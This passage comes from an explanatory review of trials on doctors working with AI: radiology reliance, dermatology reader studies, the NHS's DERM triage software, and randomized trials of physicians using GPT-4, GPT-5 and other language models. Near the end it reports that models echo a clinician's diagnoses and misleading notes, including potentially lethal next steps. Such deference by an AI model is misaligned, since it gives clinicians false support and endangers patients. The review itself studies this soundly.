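| Later, if she has learned which to reject | 2 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 88 |
| Later, if she mostly defers | 10 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 72 |

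The radiologist's agreement with the AI rises from 70% to 88% in both later rows. In one, she has become much better at judging when to trust it, but in the other she makes slightly more mistakes than before because her correction rate has fallen from 60% to 10%. An agreement rate measures only how many of the AI's flags she rejects, while calibrated reliance depends on which ones.

The hospital data may show the same problem. The software recorded how often radiologists hovered over the AI's image of a suspected clot. Those who rarely hovered and those who hovered most often both rejected about 19% of positive results, while a group in between rejected 9%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who rarely hovered bypassed the AI, while those who hovered most often examined its evidence closely.

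Later scans don't show who was right either. Judging by the reported percentages, only about 26 patients had a follow-up scan within 30 days of a rejected flag. On the follow-up scan, the AI and the radiologist agreed in 65% of cases that there was no clot and in 31% that there was one. But a clot can form or dissolve between scans, and doctors order a second scan only for patients who still worry them.

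Death rates are no better a test. Deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% of patients before the AI to 5.1% after, which is more than chance would explain, although the researchers describe mortality as roughly unchanged. But the comparison is unadjusted, and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%, so the patients may have been sicker. A better test would be to have experts reread a sample of scans with accepted and rejected flags from each year, without seeing the AI's or the original radiologist's conclusions.

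## Skin disease: advice to clinicians and AI that discharges patients

Dermatologists, like radiologists, make many diagnoses by eye, and researchers have tested AI assistance on hundreds of dermatologists at a time by showing them photographs online. In practice, though, triage has gone further than assistance. English hospitals use software called DERM to discharge some patients with suspected skin cancer before any dermatologist has seen their photographs.

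### Three ways to show one AI's opinion

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) recruited 302 clinicians from 41 countries for an early and influential reader study, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*. Just over half were dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatology trainees or general practitioners. Each test had 28 magnified images of pigmented spots, four for each of seven diagnoses, including melanoma and ordinary moles. Clinicians diagnosed each image first unaided, then with one kind of help.

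Three of the four kinds of help given to clinicians came from the same image-recognition network: a probability for each of the seven diagnoses, a single probability that the spot was malignant, and a set of similar images with known diagnoses. The fourth was the share of 511 earlier human readers who had chosen each diagnosis.

Seeing the seven probabilities raised clinicians' accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, and seeing the human readers' votes also helped. The malignancy score and the similar images didn't improve accuracy. The score doesn't identify the diagnosis, so a clinician who learns that a spot is 84% likely to be malignant still has to decide which malignant diagnosis it is. The score might help clinicians decide whether to do a biopsy, but this test didn't measure that. Clinicians took 16.5 seconds per answer with the similar images, compared with 4.6 with the probabilities, and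 they opened fewer of the images as they went on.

Tschandl and colleagues conclude that good AI support beats both AI and physicians alone, but this is true only when many clinicians' answers are pooled. The network's accuracy averaged 77.7% across the seven diagnoses, which is the fair comparison because the test had equal numbers of each. Individual clinicians with its help scored 77.0%, so they corrected roughly as many of its errors as they added. Combining the AI's probabilities with the answers of many clinicians raised accuracy to 81.0%, from 76.9% for the AI alone on the same images.

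The researchers also found a way for clinicians to benefit from the AI without consulting it. When the network identified actinic keratosis, a precancer caused by sunlight, it relied unusually heavily on the skin around the spot. The researchers taught 189 medical students to look there for sun damage, and the students' accuracy on this diagnosis rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

### Novices gained most

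The least experienced clinicians gained most from the AI's probabilities, though the link with experience was weak (a correlation of −0.18). Experts' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when they were unsure of their first diagnosis, but didn't change significantly when they were confident, because they were then usually right. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that a confident expert should ignore the AI. Novices tended to accept advice that contradicted their diagnosis even when they were confident.

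The researchers ran a second test with 155 clinicians, in which they altered some of the AI's output to favor a random wrong diagnosis. Accuracy rose by a median of 9.5 points with genuine output and fell by a median of 6.3 points with altered output. Experts also lost accuracy when the output was altered. A random wrong diagnosis is probably easier to reject than a real AI error, which is more likely to involve two conditions that look alike.

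### Better advice, wider gap

Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, studied a harder task. They showed 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors photographs of 46 skin diseases, mostly rashes such as eczema, Lyme disease and secondary syphilis. The doctors typed up to three diagnoses and then saw the AI's suggestion. They could make it their leading diagnosis, add it to their list or ignore it. After each image they learned the right answer.

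The AI was right 47% of the time. On the eight main diseases, its suggestions had these effects:

| | Dermatologists | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis right, unaided | 27% | 13% |
| Leading diagnosis right, with AI | 36% | 22% |
| Right diagnosis on the list, unaided | 37% | 17% |
| Right diagnosis on the list, with AI | 60% | 47% |

The accuracy of the leading diagnosis rose by nine points in both groups, but the primary care doctors, who were less expert, gained more when their full list of diagnoses was counted.

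Both groups' leading diagnoses were still less accurate than the AI's. The comparison favors the AI, which chose from nine options while the doctors typed answers freely. But primary care doctors who used an artificially improved version of the AI, which was right 84% of the time, gave a correct leading diagnosis only about 31% of the time. Many doctors may have cautiously added the AI's suggestion to their list without putting it first. Moving the on-screen button for changing the leading diagnosis from the top of the options to the bottom also lowered accuracy, by 12 percentage points for dermatologists and 7 for primary care doctors, about as much as the AI's advice had raised it.

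The doctors responded to how good their version of the AI was, although nobody had told them how good it was. On images where both versions made the same suggestion, dermatologists with the better version changed their answers 47% of the time, against 40% for those with the ordinary one. They probably learned how far to trust it by seeing the right answer after each case. Radiologists in ordinary practice rarely get such quick feedback.

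Unaided doctors were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The AI was about equally accurate on both, yet its advice widened the gap among primary care doctors by five points. The gap did not widen significantly among dermatologists.

Advice can raise average accuracy and widen a gap at once if doctors make better use of it for one group of patients. A made-up example with 100 patients in each group shows how:

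| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right unaided | 15 | 11 |
| Doctor wrong, AI right | 40 | 42 |
| Right suggestions the doctor adopts | 12 | 7 |
| Doctor right with AI | 27 | 18 |

The AI offers slightly more useful corrections for the patients with dark skin, but the doctor adopts only 17% of them, compared with 30% for the patients with light skin. Her average accuracy rises from 13% to 22.5%, while the accuracy gap between the two groups grows from four percentage points to nine.

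Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. The rash of Lyme disease, for example, is typically a red or pink ring on light skin but can look brown, black or purple on darker skin. A doctor who knows only the red rash might reject a correct suggestion from the AI. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the finding that primary care doctors who saw mostly or only white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin even without the AI. Checking that an AI is equally accurate across skin tones is therefore not enough, because its effect also depends on who uses it.

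### From photographs to the clinic

In *Comparison of humans versus mobile phone-powered artificial intelligence*, Menzies, Sinz and colleagues (2023) tested AI on a phone with a lens attachment at two specialist centers, in Australia and Austria. They compared the AI's answers with those of specialists and trainees, so the study did not test whether AI helps clinicians who use it.

In the first trial, doctors and AI diagnosed 172 suspicious pigmented spots that doctors had already decided to remove or biopsy, almost half of which were malignant. Matin and Dinnes (2023) report in *Diagnosis of suspicious pigmented lesions in specialist settings with artificial intelligence* that the trial researchers' own AI got 127 right, specialists 125 and novices 90. A second AI, which had beaten experts in an online reader study, got only 105. Specialists and the better AI had similar totals, but specialists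 recognized 34 of 55 melanomas and the AI 28, while the AI did better on harmless moles.

The second trial covered 5,696 spots on 66 high-risk patients. The options for each spot were to dismiss it, check it again in three months or do a biopsy. Specialists beat the best version of the AI by 0.4 or 0.5 percentage points, depending on how the researchers counted a decision to monitor. Half a point is about 28 spots. The AI did slightly worse than novices under one way of counting and slightly better under the other.

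The AI did worse at management partly because the researchers had built it to name diagnoses. They had to set thresholds to turn its probabilities into decisions, and they think better ones may be possible. The mix of cases was also completely different. Only 18 of the 5,696 spots were malignant, so an AI that slightly overestimates the risk of cancer will recommend many needless biopsies. A clinician can also compare a mole with the patient's other moles, which helps when a patient has dozens.

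As in breast screening, cancers are too rare here for these overall accuracy scores to show which side would miss more of them.

There is still little evidence on AI assistance in real clinics. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a 2026 meta-analysis, cites a study at 29 German centers in which AI assistance improved melanoma recognition, but by less than in reader studies. Another 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, had only one set of results for AI-assisted assessment.

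Newer AI has not removed the advantage of experience. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) describes a study in which a modern image model did better than less experienced clinicians but worse than experts. General-purpose models may be weaker still. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, Lynch (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on 200 biopsied lesions, and they diagnosed 42% correctly. A 2015 image network that Lynch had fine-tuned on public skin images was right on 62%.

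### How DERM discharges patients

DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, is used after a general practitioner has urgently referred a patient for suspected skin cancer. NHS dermatology departments get about 700,000 such referrals a year, and the great majority of the patients don't have cancer. Trained staff photograph the spot through a magnifying lens attached to a phone. DERM then assigns the spot to one of seven categories, or to the most serious if more than one fits.

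If the result is benign, the hospital can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway, with advice on what changes to watch for. If it is cancer or precancer, a dermatologist looks at the images and decides what to do. This is the gatekeeper form of triage, like the automatic clearing of low-scoring mammograms. DERM went live across 18 hospital trusts in South East England in October 2026, according to *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026).

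The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and devices, at first opposed routine use of DERM. Its August 2024 draft, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, called for more research first. The final guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allows use for three years while hospitals and the company collect more evidence. The recommendation changed after a panel that hears complaints about NICE's procedures decided that the committee had not followed its own framework for early approvals. The panel based its decision on benefits and risks that the committee had already accepted, not on a new test of DERM. NICE updated its evidence plan in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

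Hospitals must monitor DERM's accuracy, and a clinician must also review the images of patients with black or brown skin. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* adds that patients should give informed consent. It advises hospitals to consider having a clinician check DERM's results at first, and to let DERM discharge patients by itself once they are confident in how it works locally.

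### Missed cancers and avoided referrals

The best estimate of what happens without a clinician's check comes from Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*, an independent assessment for NICE. They analyzed data that Skin Analytics had supplied from Birmingham and London. Scaled to 1,000 lesions, their results are:

| | Needed referral | Did not | Total |
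|---|---|---|---|
| DERM refers | 171 | 306 | 477 |
| DERM discharges | 8 | 515 | 523 |
| Total | 179 | 821 | 1,000 |

Most of the eight missed cancers would be basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread. Two or three would be melanomas or squamous cell carcinomas, which are more dangerous. The true number of misses could be higher, because without a biopsy the comparison usually relied on a dermatologist's opinion. A cancer that both DERM and the dermatologist considered benign would count as a correct discharge.

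The table also leaves out lesions that DERM can't assess, such as those under hair or nails, or on the palms and soles. These make up about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway. Discharging half of the rest would remove about 39% of the total, and NHS England expects a reduction of around 30%.

How much DERM saves depends on what it replaces. NICE reports two studies that compared it with dermatologists:

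| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First study: DERM | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| First study: dermatologist viewing photographs | 97.0% | 71.9% |
| Second study: DERM | 96.0% | 45.0% |
| Second study: dermatologist in person | 93.8% | 77.4% |

Neither study tested whether the sensitivities were equivalent, and the confidence intervals overlap. Where dermatologists already review photographs, DERM clears about as many benign lesions as they do, so using it saves their reviewing time. Dermatologists who see patients in person clear far more benign lesions, but every patient needs an appointment.

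Avoiding an urgent referral doesn't always save a dermatologist's time, because DERM recognizes only a limited range of benign conditions and a patient whose rash or growth isn't cancer may still need a diagnosis. NICE's clinical experts worried that many of these patients would move to the routine waiting list.

A more recent study, *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (2026), covers DERM's first three months in a department in North West England. DERM's sensitivity was 95.3%, compared with 88.5% for dermatologists. When DERM diagnosed cancer, it was right 46.5% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the dermatologists. The study mainly compared diagnoses with biopsy results, so these figures are less informative about cancers in patients discharged without a biopsy.

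### What a second look costs

Having a clinician check every discharge would catch some of the missed cancers but undo much of the saving. At two NHS trusts, the second reader overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's discharges. NICE cites an estimate that such checks could raise sensitivity from 95% to around 98%.

If those figures held for the 1,000 lesions in the table, someone would review all 523 discharges and refer 210 to 260 of them to a dermatologist. This would find about five more cancers, or one for every 40 to 50 extra referrals. The estimate is rough because it combines results from different hospitals. At the two trusts with the high overturn rates, none of the overturned lesions that doctors biopsied was malignant.

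In a Leicestershire survey that Walton and colleagues report, only 17% of consultants agreed that dermatologists did not need to review DERM's benign results, though the number who responded is unknown. Patients in another study were more comfortable with a computer helping doctors than replacing them, but most preferred a computer's assessment to waiting weeks for an appointment.

For people with black or brown skin, the reason for a check is the lack of data. The company's figures show no missed cancers in this group, but skin cancer is rare in people with darker skin. One study that Walton and colleagues reviewed assessed 159 lesions on brown or black skin. Only three of those with a final diagnosis were cancers or precancers, and DERM referred all three. An AI that missed a third of such lesions would still catch all three about 30% of the time.

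The clinician's check has a weakness too, since Groh and colleagues found that doctors were also less accurate on dark skin, at least for rashes. NICE wants studies to compare DERM with dermatologists reviewing photographs of patients with dark skin, and its clinical experts advised measuring skin color with an instrument instead of sorting people into a few skin types.

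## Doctors with GPT-4 scored below GPT-4 alone

Mammography and skin-lesion software answers a narrow question about an image. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can read a patient's written history and test results and suggest diagnoses, further tests and treatments. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an influential early trial, found that access to GPT-4 raised doctors' scores on difficult cases little, if at all. GPT-4 alone scored well above the doctors on the same cases.

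### Fifty physicians and six written cases

Goh and colleagues recruited 50 US physicians in late 2023, most of them in internal medicine. About half were residents, who are still in specialist training, and the median time in practice was three years. Half the physicians, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus as well as their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. The other half had only the normal resources. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six cases.

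Each case described a real patient's history, examination and first test results. The cases came from a set used to test diagnostic software in the 1990s. The set had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have seen the cases in training. The researchers avoided simple cases and extremely rare diseases. They also replaced terms that would give away the diagnosis, so "livedo reticularis" became a purple, red, lacy rash.

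For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses and the findings for and against each one. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and suggested up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from gave one point for each plausible diagnosis, up to two for the findings that supported it, and up to two for the findings against it. The final diagnosis was worth two points, and suitable next steps earned additional points.

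Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjusting for differences between physicians and between cases, the gain was two percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8). The researchers also ran each case through GPT-4 three times, and its median score was 92%. In the adjusted comparison, GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians without it (confidence interval 2 to 30).

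### What "GPT-4 alone" measures

GPT-4 alone was not a randomized arm of the trial, but this matters less than it would with a third group of people, because GPT-4 answered the same cases as the physicians. A bigger problem is that the conditions differed. The researchers had refined GPT-4's prompt using published advice, whereas the physicians got no training in prompting. The physicians also typically spent about nine minutes reading, thinking and typing for each case, and may have shortened their answers to save time or effort, a pressure that didn't apply to GPT-4.

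More than half of the points were for listing findings that supported or opposed each diagnosis, so a physician who recognized the disease but wrote little would have scored badly. GPT-4's score of 92% therefore doesn't mean that it made the right diagnosis 92% of the time. On the final diagnosis, physicians with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right compared with physicians without it (confidence interval 0.9 to 4.0). GPT-4 may have helped them more with the diagnosis itself than the main score suggests, but the trial was too small to tell.

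The study also used only six cases. GPT-4's result rests on 18 answers, three per case, and one model's answers to the same case are likely to be similar. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* reported less favorable results for models of that period. It pooled 83 studies, in which GPT-4 was the most common model. AI was about as accurate as non-expert physicians and 15.8 percentage points less accurate than experts, although most of the studies had a high risk of bias.

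Finally, clinicians had already done part of the work by questioning and examining each patient and deciding what belonged in the summary. Goh and colleagues warn against taking their result as support for AI diagnosis without a physician's oversight.

The trial shows that much of what GPT-4 could offer never reached the physicians' answers, though it can't show who would do better with real patients. Every physician in the GPT-4 group had a tool that could write an answer scoring about 92% if given the case and a good prompt. Copying out that answer would have earned far more than the group's 76%.

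### Prompting, searching and dismissed suggestions

Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians might have done better with training in prompting, and *From Tool to Teammate* tested a customized GPT-4 partly in response. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* (Siden, Kerman and colleagues, 2025) checked that explanation against the physicians' chat logs from this trial and a later one on treatment decisions.

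Siden and colleagues sorted 253 completed cases by how much of the case the physician had given GPT-4. Some physicians pasted in all of it, some pasted in parts, some wrote their own summary, and some typed short queries as they would into a search engine. No approach did better than the others in either trial, although the researchers had expected physicians who supplied more of the case to score higher.

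Missing information is a popular explanation for the gap, but it can't account for the scores of physicians who pasted in the whole case, because they gave GPT-4 the same facts the researchers did. Using GPT-4 as a search engine, another popular explanation, doesn't seem to be the cause either, because physicians who did so scored no worse than the rest.

The evidence isn't conclusive, because the physicians chose their own approach. Those who already knew the answer might have typed one quick query while those who were stumped pasted in everything, which could hide a real benefit from pasting. Siden and colleagues also couldn't reliably classify how physicians worded their instructions, so better wording might still have helped.

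Another possibility is that physicians dismissed good suggestions from GPT-4. The trial didn't record what they thought before they consulted it, so we can't tell from its scores how often this happened. Interviews make it plausible, because the 22 physicians in Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026), *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*, tried GPT-4 on three mock cases and described judging its answers by what they already knew. This works well for catching nonsense but badly when the physician knows little about the right diagnosis, which is when she most needs the suggestion.

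Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave complex kidney cases to 97 doctors, about three-quarters of them kidney specialists. Doctors in the AI group listed their top three diagnoses, saw a suggestion from GPT-5, a 2025 model, and could then revise the list. Their final lists included the right diagnosis 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for doctors without AI. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

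In 178 answers, the doctor's first list was wrong and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected only 85 of these, although adding a diagnosis to a list of three has little downside. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion.

These counts set a minimum for the loss rate, the share of cases the AI got right in which the doctor's final answer was wrong. GPT-5 was right in the 178 cases and possibly in the other 69, so in at most 247. Doctors' final answers were wrong in 93 of those, so the loss rate was at least 38%. This is automation neglect, and slow typing can't explain it because only the diagnoses counted. Dismissal is therefore the best-supported explanation for the GPT-4 result too, though the evidence for it comes from a different model, specialty and format.

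### A second trial, on treatment decisions

The same team ran another trial at the same time, with a better result for physicians using AI. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, asked 92 physicians what to do next in five patient cases. Such questions often have no single right answer. When a hospital patient's scan happens to reveal a two-centimeter lung lump, for example, an immediate biopsy may be best for someone unlikely to return, while repeat scans may be better for someone with a short life expectancy.

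A panel of five experts wrote the scoring guide for each case and gave credit for every answer it considered reasonable. Nobody was expected to list them all, so the scores were low:

| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without GPT-4 | 35.7% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 43.0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 43.7% |

Using GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by an adjusted 6.5 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). Physicians with GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, though the confidence interval for the difference was wide, from 7 points in the physicians' favor to 9 in GPT-4's.

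### Why the two results differ

The two trials may disagree less than they appear to. The gain was 2 points in the first and 6.5 in the second, and chance could easily produce that gap between trials this small. The second trial also had nearly twice as many physicians, which made a gain easier to detect. The trials differ more in GPT-4's lead over unaided physicians, which was 16 points on diagnosis and 7 on treatment, though both figures are imprecise.

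The tasks also differ in how easily a physician can use a suggestion. She may have to give up her own diagnosis to accept GPT-4's, but she can add its points to her own treatment plan, and the second trial didn't deduct marks for wrong answers. Longer answers scored higher, and adjusting for length reduced the gain from using GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7. The extra length could reflect more thorough care or just more items that matched the scoring guide. One reviewer, who didn't know which group had written each response, judged that severe harm was possible in 7.7% of responses with GPT-4 and 7.5% without.

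Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each treatment case. Goh and colleagues suggest that using it helped by making them pause to think. But the gain in their scores was still 5.4 points after adjusting for time, so the extra time explains little of it.

The format may also have mattered. Physicians received the treatment cases in stages and couldn't change earlier answers. The trial didn't compare this with showing the whole case at once, so its effect is unknown.

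The doctors' opinion of GPT-4 doesn't explain the difference. Physicians interviewed by Siden and colleagues generally disliked its answers to treatment questions, which they found too broad, and relied more on their own experience. Yet Goh and colleagues found a clear gain in treatment decisions.

### Doctors who had training first

If physicians fail to benefit because they don't know how to use a language model, training should help. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues trained 60 doctors in Pakistan in what these models can and can't do, then gave a randomly chosen half access to one (GPT-4o, according to LUMS, the researchers' university). The doctors with access scored 71.4% on written cases and those without scored 42.6%, a difference of 27.5 points after adjustment. The model alone still scored 11.5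 points higher than the doctors using it.

This is a far larger gain than in the American trials, but it doesn't show that the training worked. Both groups had the training, so the trial measures only the effect of access to the model. Measuring the effect of training would require a trial that gives every doctor the model and trains only half of them. The Pakistani doctors also started from a much lower score than the Americans in the diagnosis trial, which left more room to improve.

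Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes the first Goh trial as the only randomized trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning and concludes that AI has not improved doctors' performance on such tasks. But the Pakistani and nephrology trials had already appeared, and both found large gains.

### A certified product in rheumatology

In another trial, ALLIANCE, AI saved physicians time but improved their accuracy no more than conventional search tools did. Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) randomized 82 physicians at seven hospitals in Germany and Norway to use either conventional search tools or Prof. Valmed, a language-model product certified for medical use in Europe. The share of cases in which the physician's top choice was right rose from 22.2% unaided to 33.3% with the AI, and from 23.3% unaided to 35.0% with conventional tools. Physicians took 94 seconds a case with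 the AI and 206 seconds with conventional tools.

MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that Prof. Valmed alone was also right 33.3% of the time, so the physicians using it did not score below the AI alone. It adds that exploratory analyses suggested substantial over-reliance on the AI, while under-reliance was uncommon, the reverse of the nephrology trial. Physicians with the AI rated their confidence at 57% on average, far above their accuracy.

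ALLIANCE used only three cases, all from published reports of uncommon diseases. A product that always solved one of them and never the other two would score 33.3%, so the trial gives only a rough idea of how accurate Prof. Valmed is.

Without a control group, a study can't separate the benefit of AI from the benefit of a second attempt. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, which had no control group, 42 orthopedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases before and after they saw suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. The gains are large enough that the AI probably caused much of them, but ALLIANCE's control group gained almost 12 points from a second attempt with ordinary tools.

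The randomized trials with a score for the AI alone compare as follows:

| Trial | AI | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, treatment | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Qazi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
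| Kremer and colleagues | Prof. Valmed | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The scores measure different things, so they are comparable only within a row. Doctors using the AI did not score clearly above the AI alone in any of the five trials. They made up about an eighth of the AI's lead over unaided doctors in the first trial, half in nephrology and 70% in Pakistan. A more accurate model did not by itself close the gap, since kidney doctors using GPT-5 still scored about 20 points below GPT-5 alone.

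### The average gain across 42 studies

Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, combined 15 studies of doctors working with and without language models. Their 2026 update covers 42 studies and puts the average gain at *g* = 0.22, with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.27. The measure is called Hedges' *g*, and it puts results from different scoring systems on one scale:

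*g* = *J* × (mean with AI − mean without AI) ÷ *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. *J* is a correction for small samples and is close to 1 in all but tiny studies. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.22 means the average doctor with AI scores higher than about 59% of doctors without it. Where each answer is either right or wrong, the same *g* corresponds roughly to an improvement from 50% right to 60%.

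The average combines specialties and models with very different results, and most of the studies were preprints or simulations. It also compares doctors using AI only to doctors without it, so it doesn't show whether doctors using AI did better or worse than the AI alone.

The average *g* of 0.22 would be worth about 3.6 points in the first GPT-4 trial, assuming the standard deviation of about 16 points that Goh and colleagues expected when they planned it. They recruited enough physicians to reliably detect a gain of 8 points, so they would probably have missed a gain of 3.6. A gain of that size is well within their confidence interval, which ran from −4 to 8 points.

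## Whether the doctor or the AI should give the first opinion

In the first GPT-4 trial, physicians could consult the model when and how they liked, and their answers reflected little of what it could offer. Several of the same researchers then ran a trial that fixed the order in which the physician and the AI gave their opinions. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave the same six cases to 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and scored the answers in the same way. The AI gave the first opinion for some physicians and the second for the others.

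### Two orders and a written comparison

The AI was GPT-4 with a long custom prompt and no extra training. In the AI-first workflow, the physician pasted in the case and read the AI's analysis, which ranked five possible diagnoses, gave evidence for and against each, and suggested seven next steps. She then wrote her own answer. In the AI-second workflow, she answered first, using ordinary resources such as UpToDate. She then pasted in the case and her answer, read the AI's analysis, and kept or revised her answer.

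In both workflows, the AI could also write a synthesis of the two opinions, a table that listed each candidate diagnosis, showed whether it came from the physician, the AI or both, and briefly critiqued it. The AI-second group was meant to see the table straight after the AI's analysis, but the AI left it out in 10% of cases. The table was optional for the AI-first group. Physicians could then ask the AI questions or argue with it. One pointed out that the AI had described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was only 99.6°F.

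| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Physicians, AI second | 82% |
| Physicians, AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The 87% is from the paper's results section. The abstract gives 90%.)

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could have missed a smaller but useful one. Given the interval, putting the AI first could be much better than putting it second, but the reverse is unlikely.

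The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (confidence interval 1.1 to 16), the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient. But these were worth only four of the 19 points for each case, so the difference is about a third of a point. It was also one of several secondary results, and the confidence interval is probably too narrow because the researchers treated every case as independent, although each physician completed about four. The two groups scored almost the same on listing evidence for and against each diagnosis.

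The trial randomized physicians to use AI first or second, so no group worked without AI throughout. The 75% comes from the AI-second group's first answers. Their rise to 82% therefore includes any improvement they would have made by reconsidering the case without AI. The AI-first group's lead over those first answers is stronger evidence because it compares randomly assigned groups. Even so, physicians who know they can revise their answers may take less care over the first ones.

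In the earlier trial, physicians using GPT-4 scored only 76% on these cases, while those without it scored about the same in both trials. Everett and colleagues credit the new design for the improvement. They may be right, but only 8% of their physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The AI's analysis also had nearly the same parts as the answer sheet, so physicians could easily transfer it.

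### The AI's second opinion is not independent

In the AI-second workflow, the AI received the case and the physician's answer together, although the prompt told it to analyze the case before considering that answer. Everett and colleagues sampled 29 cases from each group, covering two of the six patients, and checked how often the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the AI had received the physician's answer and in 3% when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

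This is anchoring, or staying too close to the first opinion one has seen or formed, but here the AI anchors on the doctor's opinion. A physician who finds her three diagnoses on the AI's list will naturally take that as support. If the AI would have produced the same three only 3% of the time without seeing hers, most of that apparent support comes from the AI repeating her diagnoses. The image software used in breast screening doesn't have this problem, because it never receives the radiologist's reading.

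Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how much harm the echo can do. They ran 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 21 versions of eight language models from 2025 or earlier. Each model analyzed each case without notes, with an expert's notes, and with misleading notes. The expert's notes included the right diagnosis among several others. The misleading notes left it out and recommended next steps that an inexperienced doctor might choose. As in the earlier trial, the researchers prompted the models to do their own analysis.

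With the expert's notes, the models listed the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of this gain came from copying, since the answer was in the notes, and Lopez and colleagues couldn't separate copying from better reasoning. With the misleading notes, the models listed the right diagnosis 5.4 points less often. Some models dropped it because it was missing from the doctor's list, even though nobody had argued against it.

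These averages make the influence look more helpful than it is. A doctor who has already listed the right diagnosis gains little from seeing it again, though the AI might move it up her list. The influence hurts the doctor who hasn't thought of that diagnosis, and she is the one the second opinion is supposed to help.

The models differed enormously in how well they resisted misleading notes:

| Model | Change in how often it listed the right diagnosis |
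|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | −10.4 |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning | −1.7 to −4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.7 to +0.2 |

"Reasoning" here means working through the problem at length before answering. More reasoning made GPT-5 and the Chinese model Qwen3 more resistant, but had no consistent effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points.

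Models also repeated the bad next steps. Reviewers thought some of these steps could kill the patient. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of those steps at least once, and the best version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average share repeated across all the models from 32% to 5% and still retained 73% of the expert's helpful steps.

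A simpler remedy is to tell the AI that the doctor might be wrong. Lopez and colleagues tried adding "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the notes, describing the user as an inexperienced clinician in the system's instructions, and doing both. They tested these prompts on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three prompts restored the diagnoses that misleading notes had removed from the AI's list, and none reduced the benefit of the expert's notes. A hospital could therefore add such a line to every case instead of relying on doctors to say when they are unsure, since a doctor who is wrong often doesn't feel unsure.

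The prompts did little to move the right diagnosis back to the top of the list with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 also still repeated many of the most dangerous steps.

### Arguing with the AI

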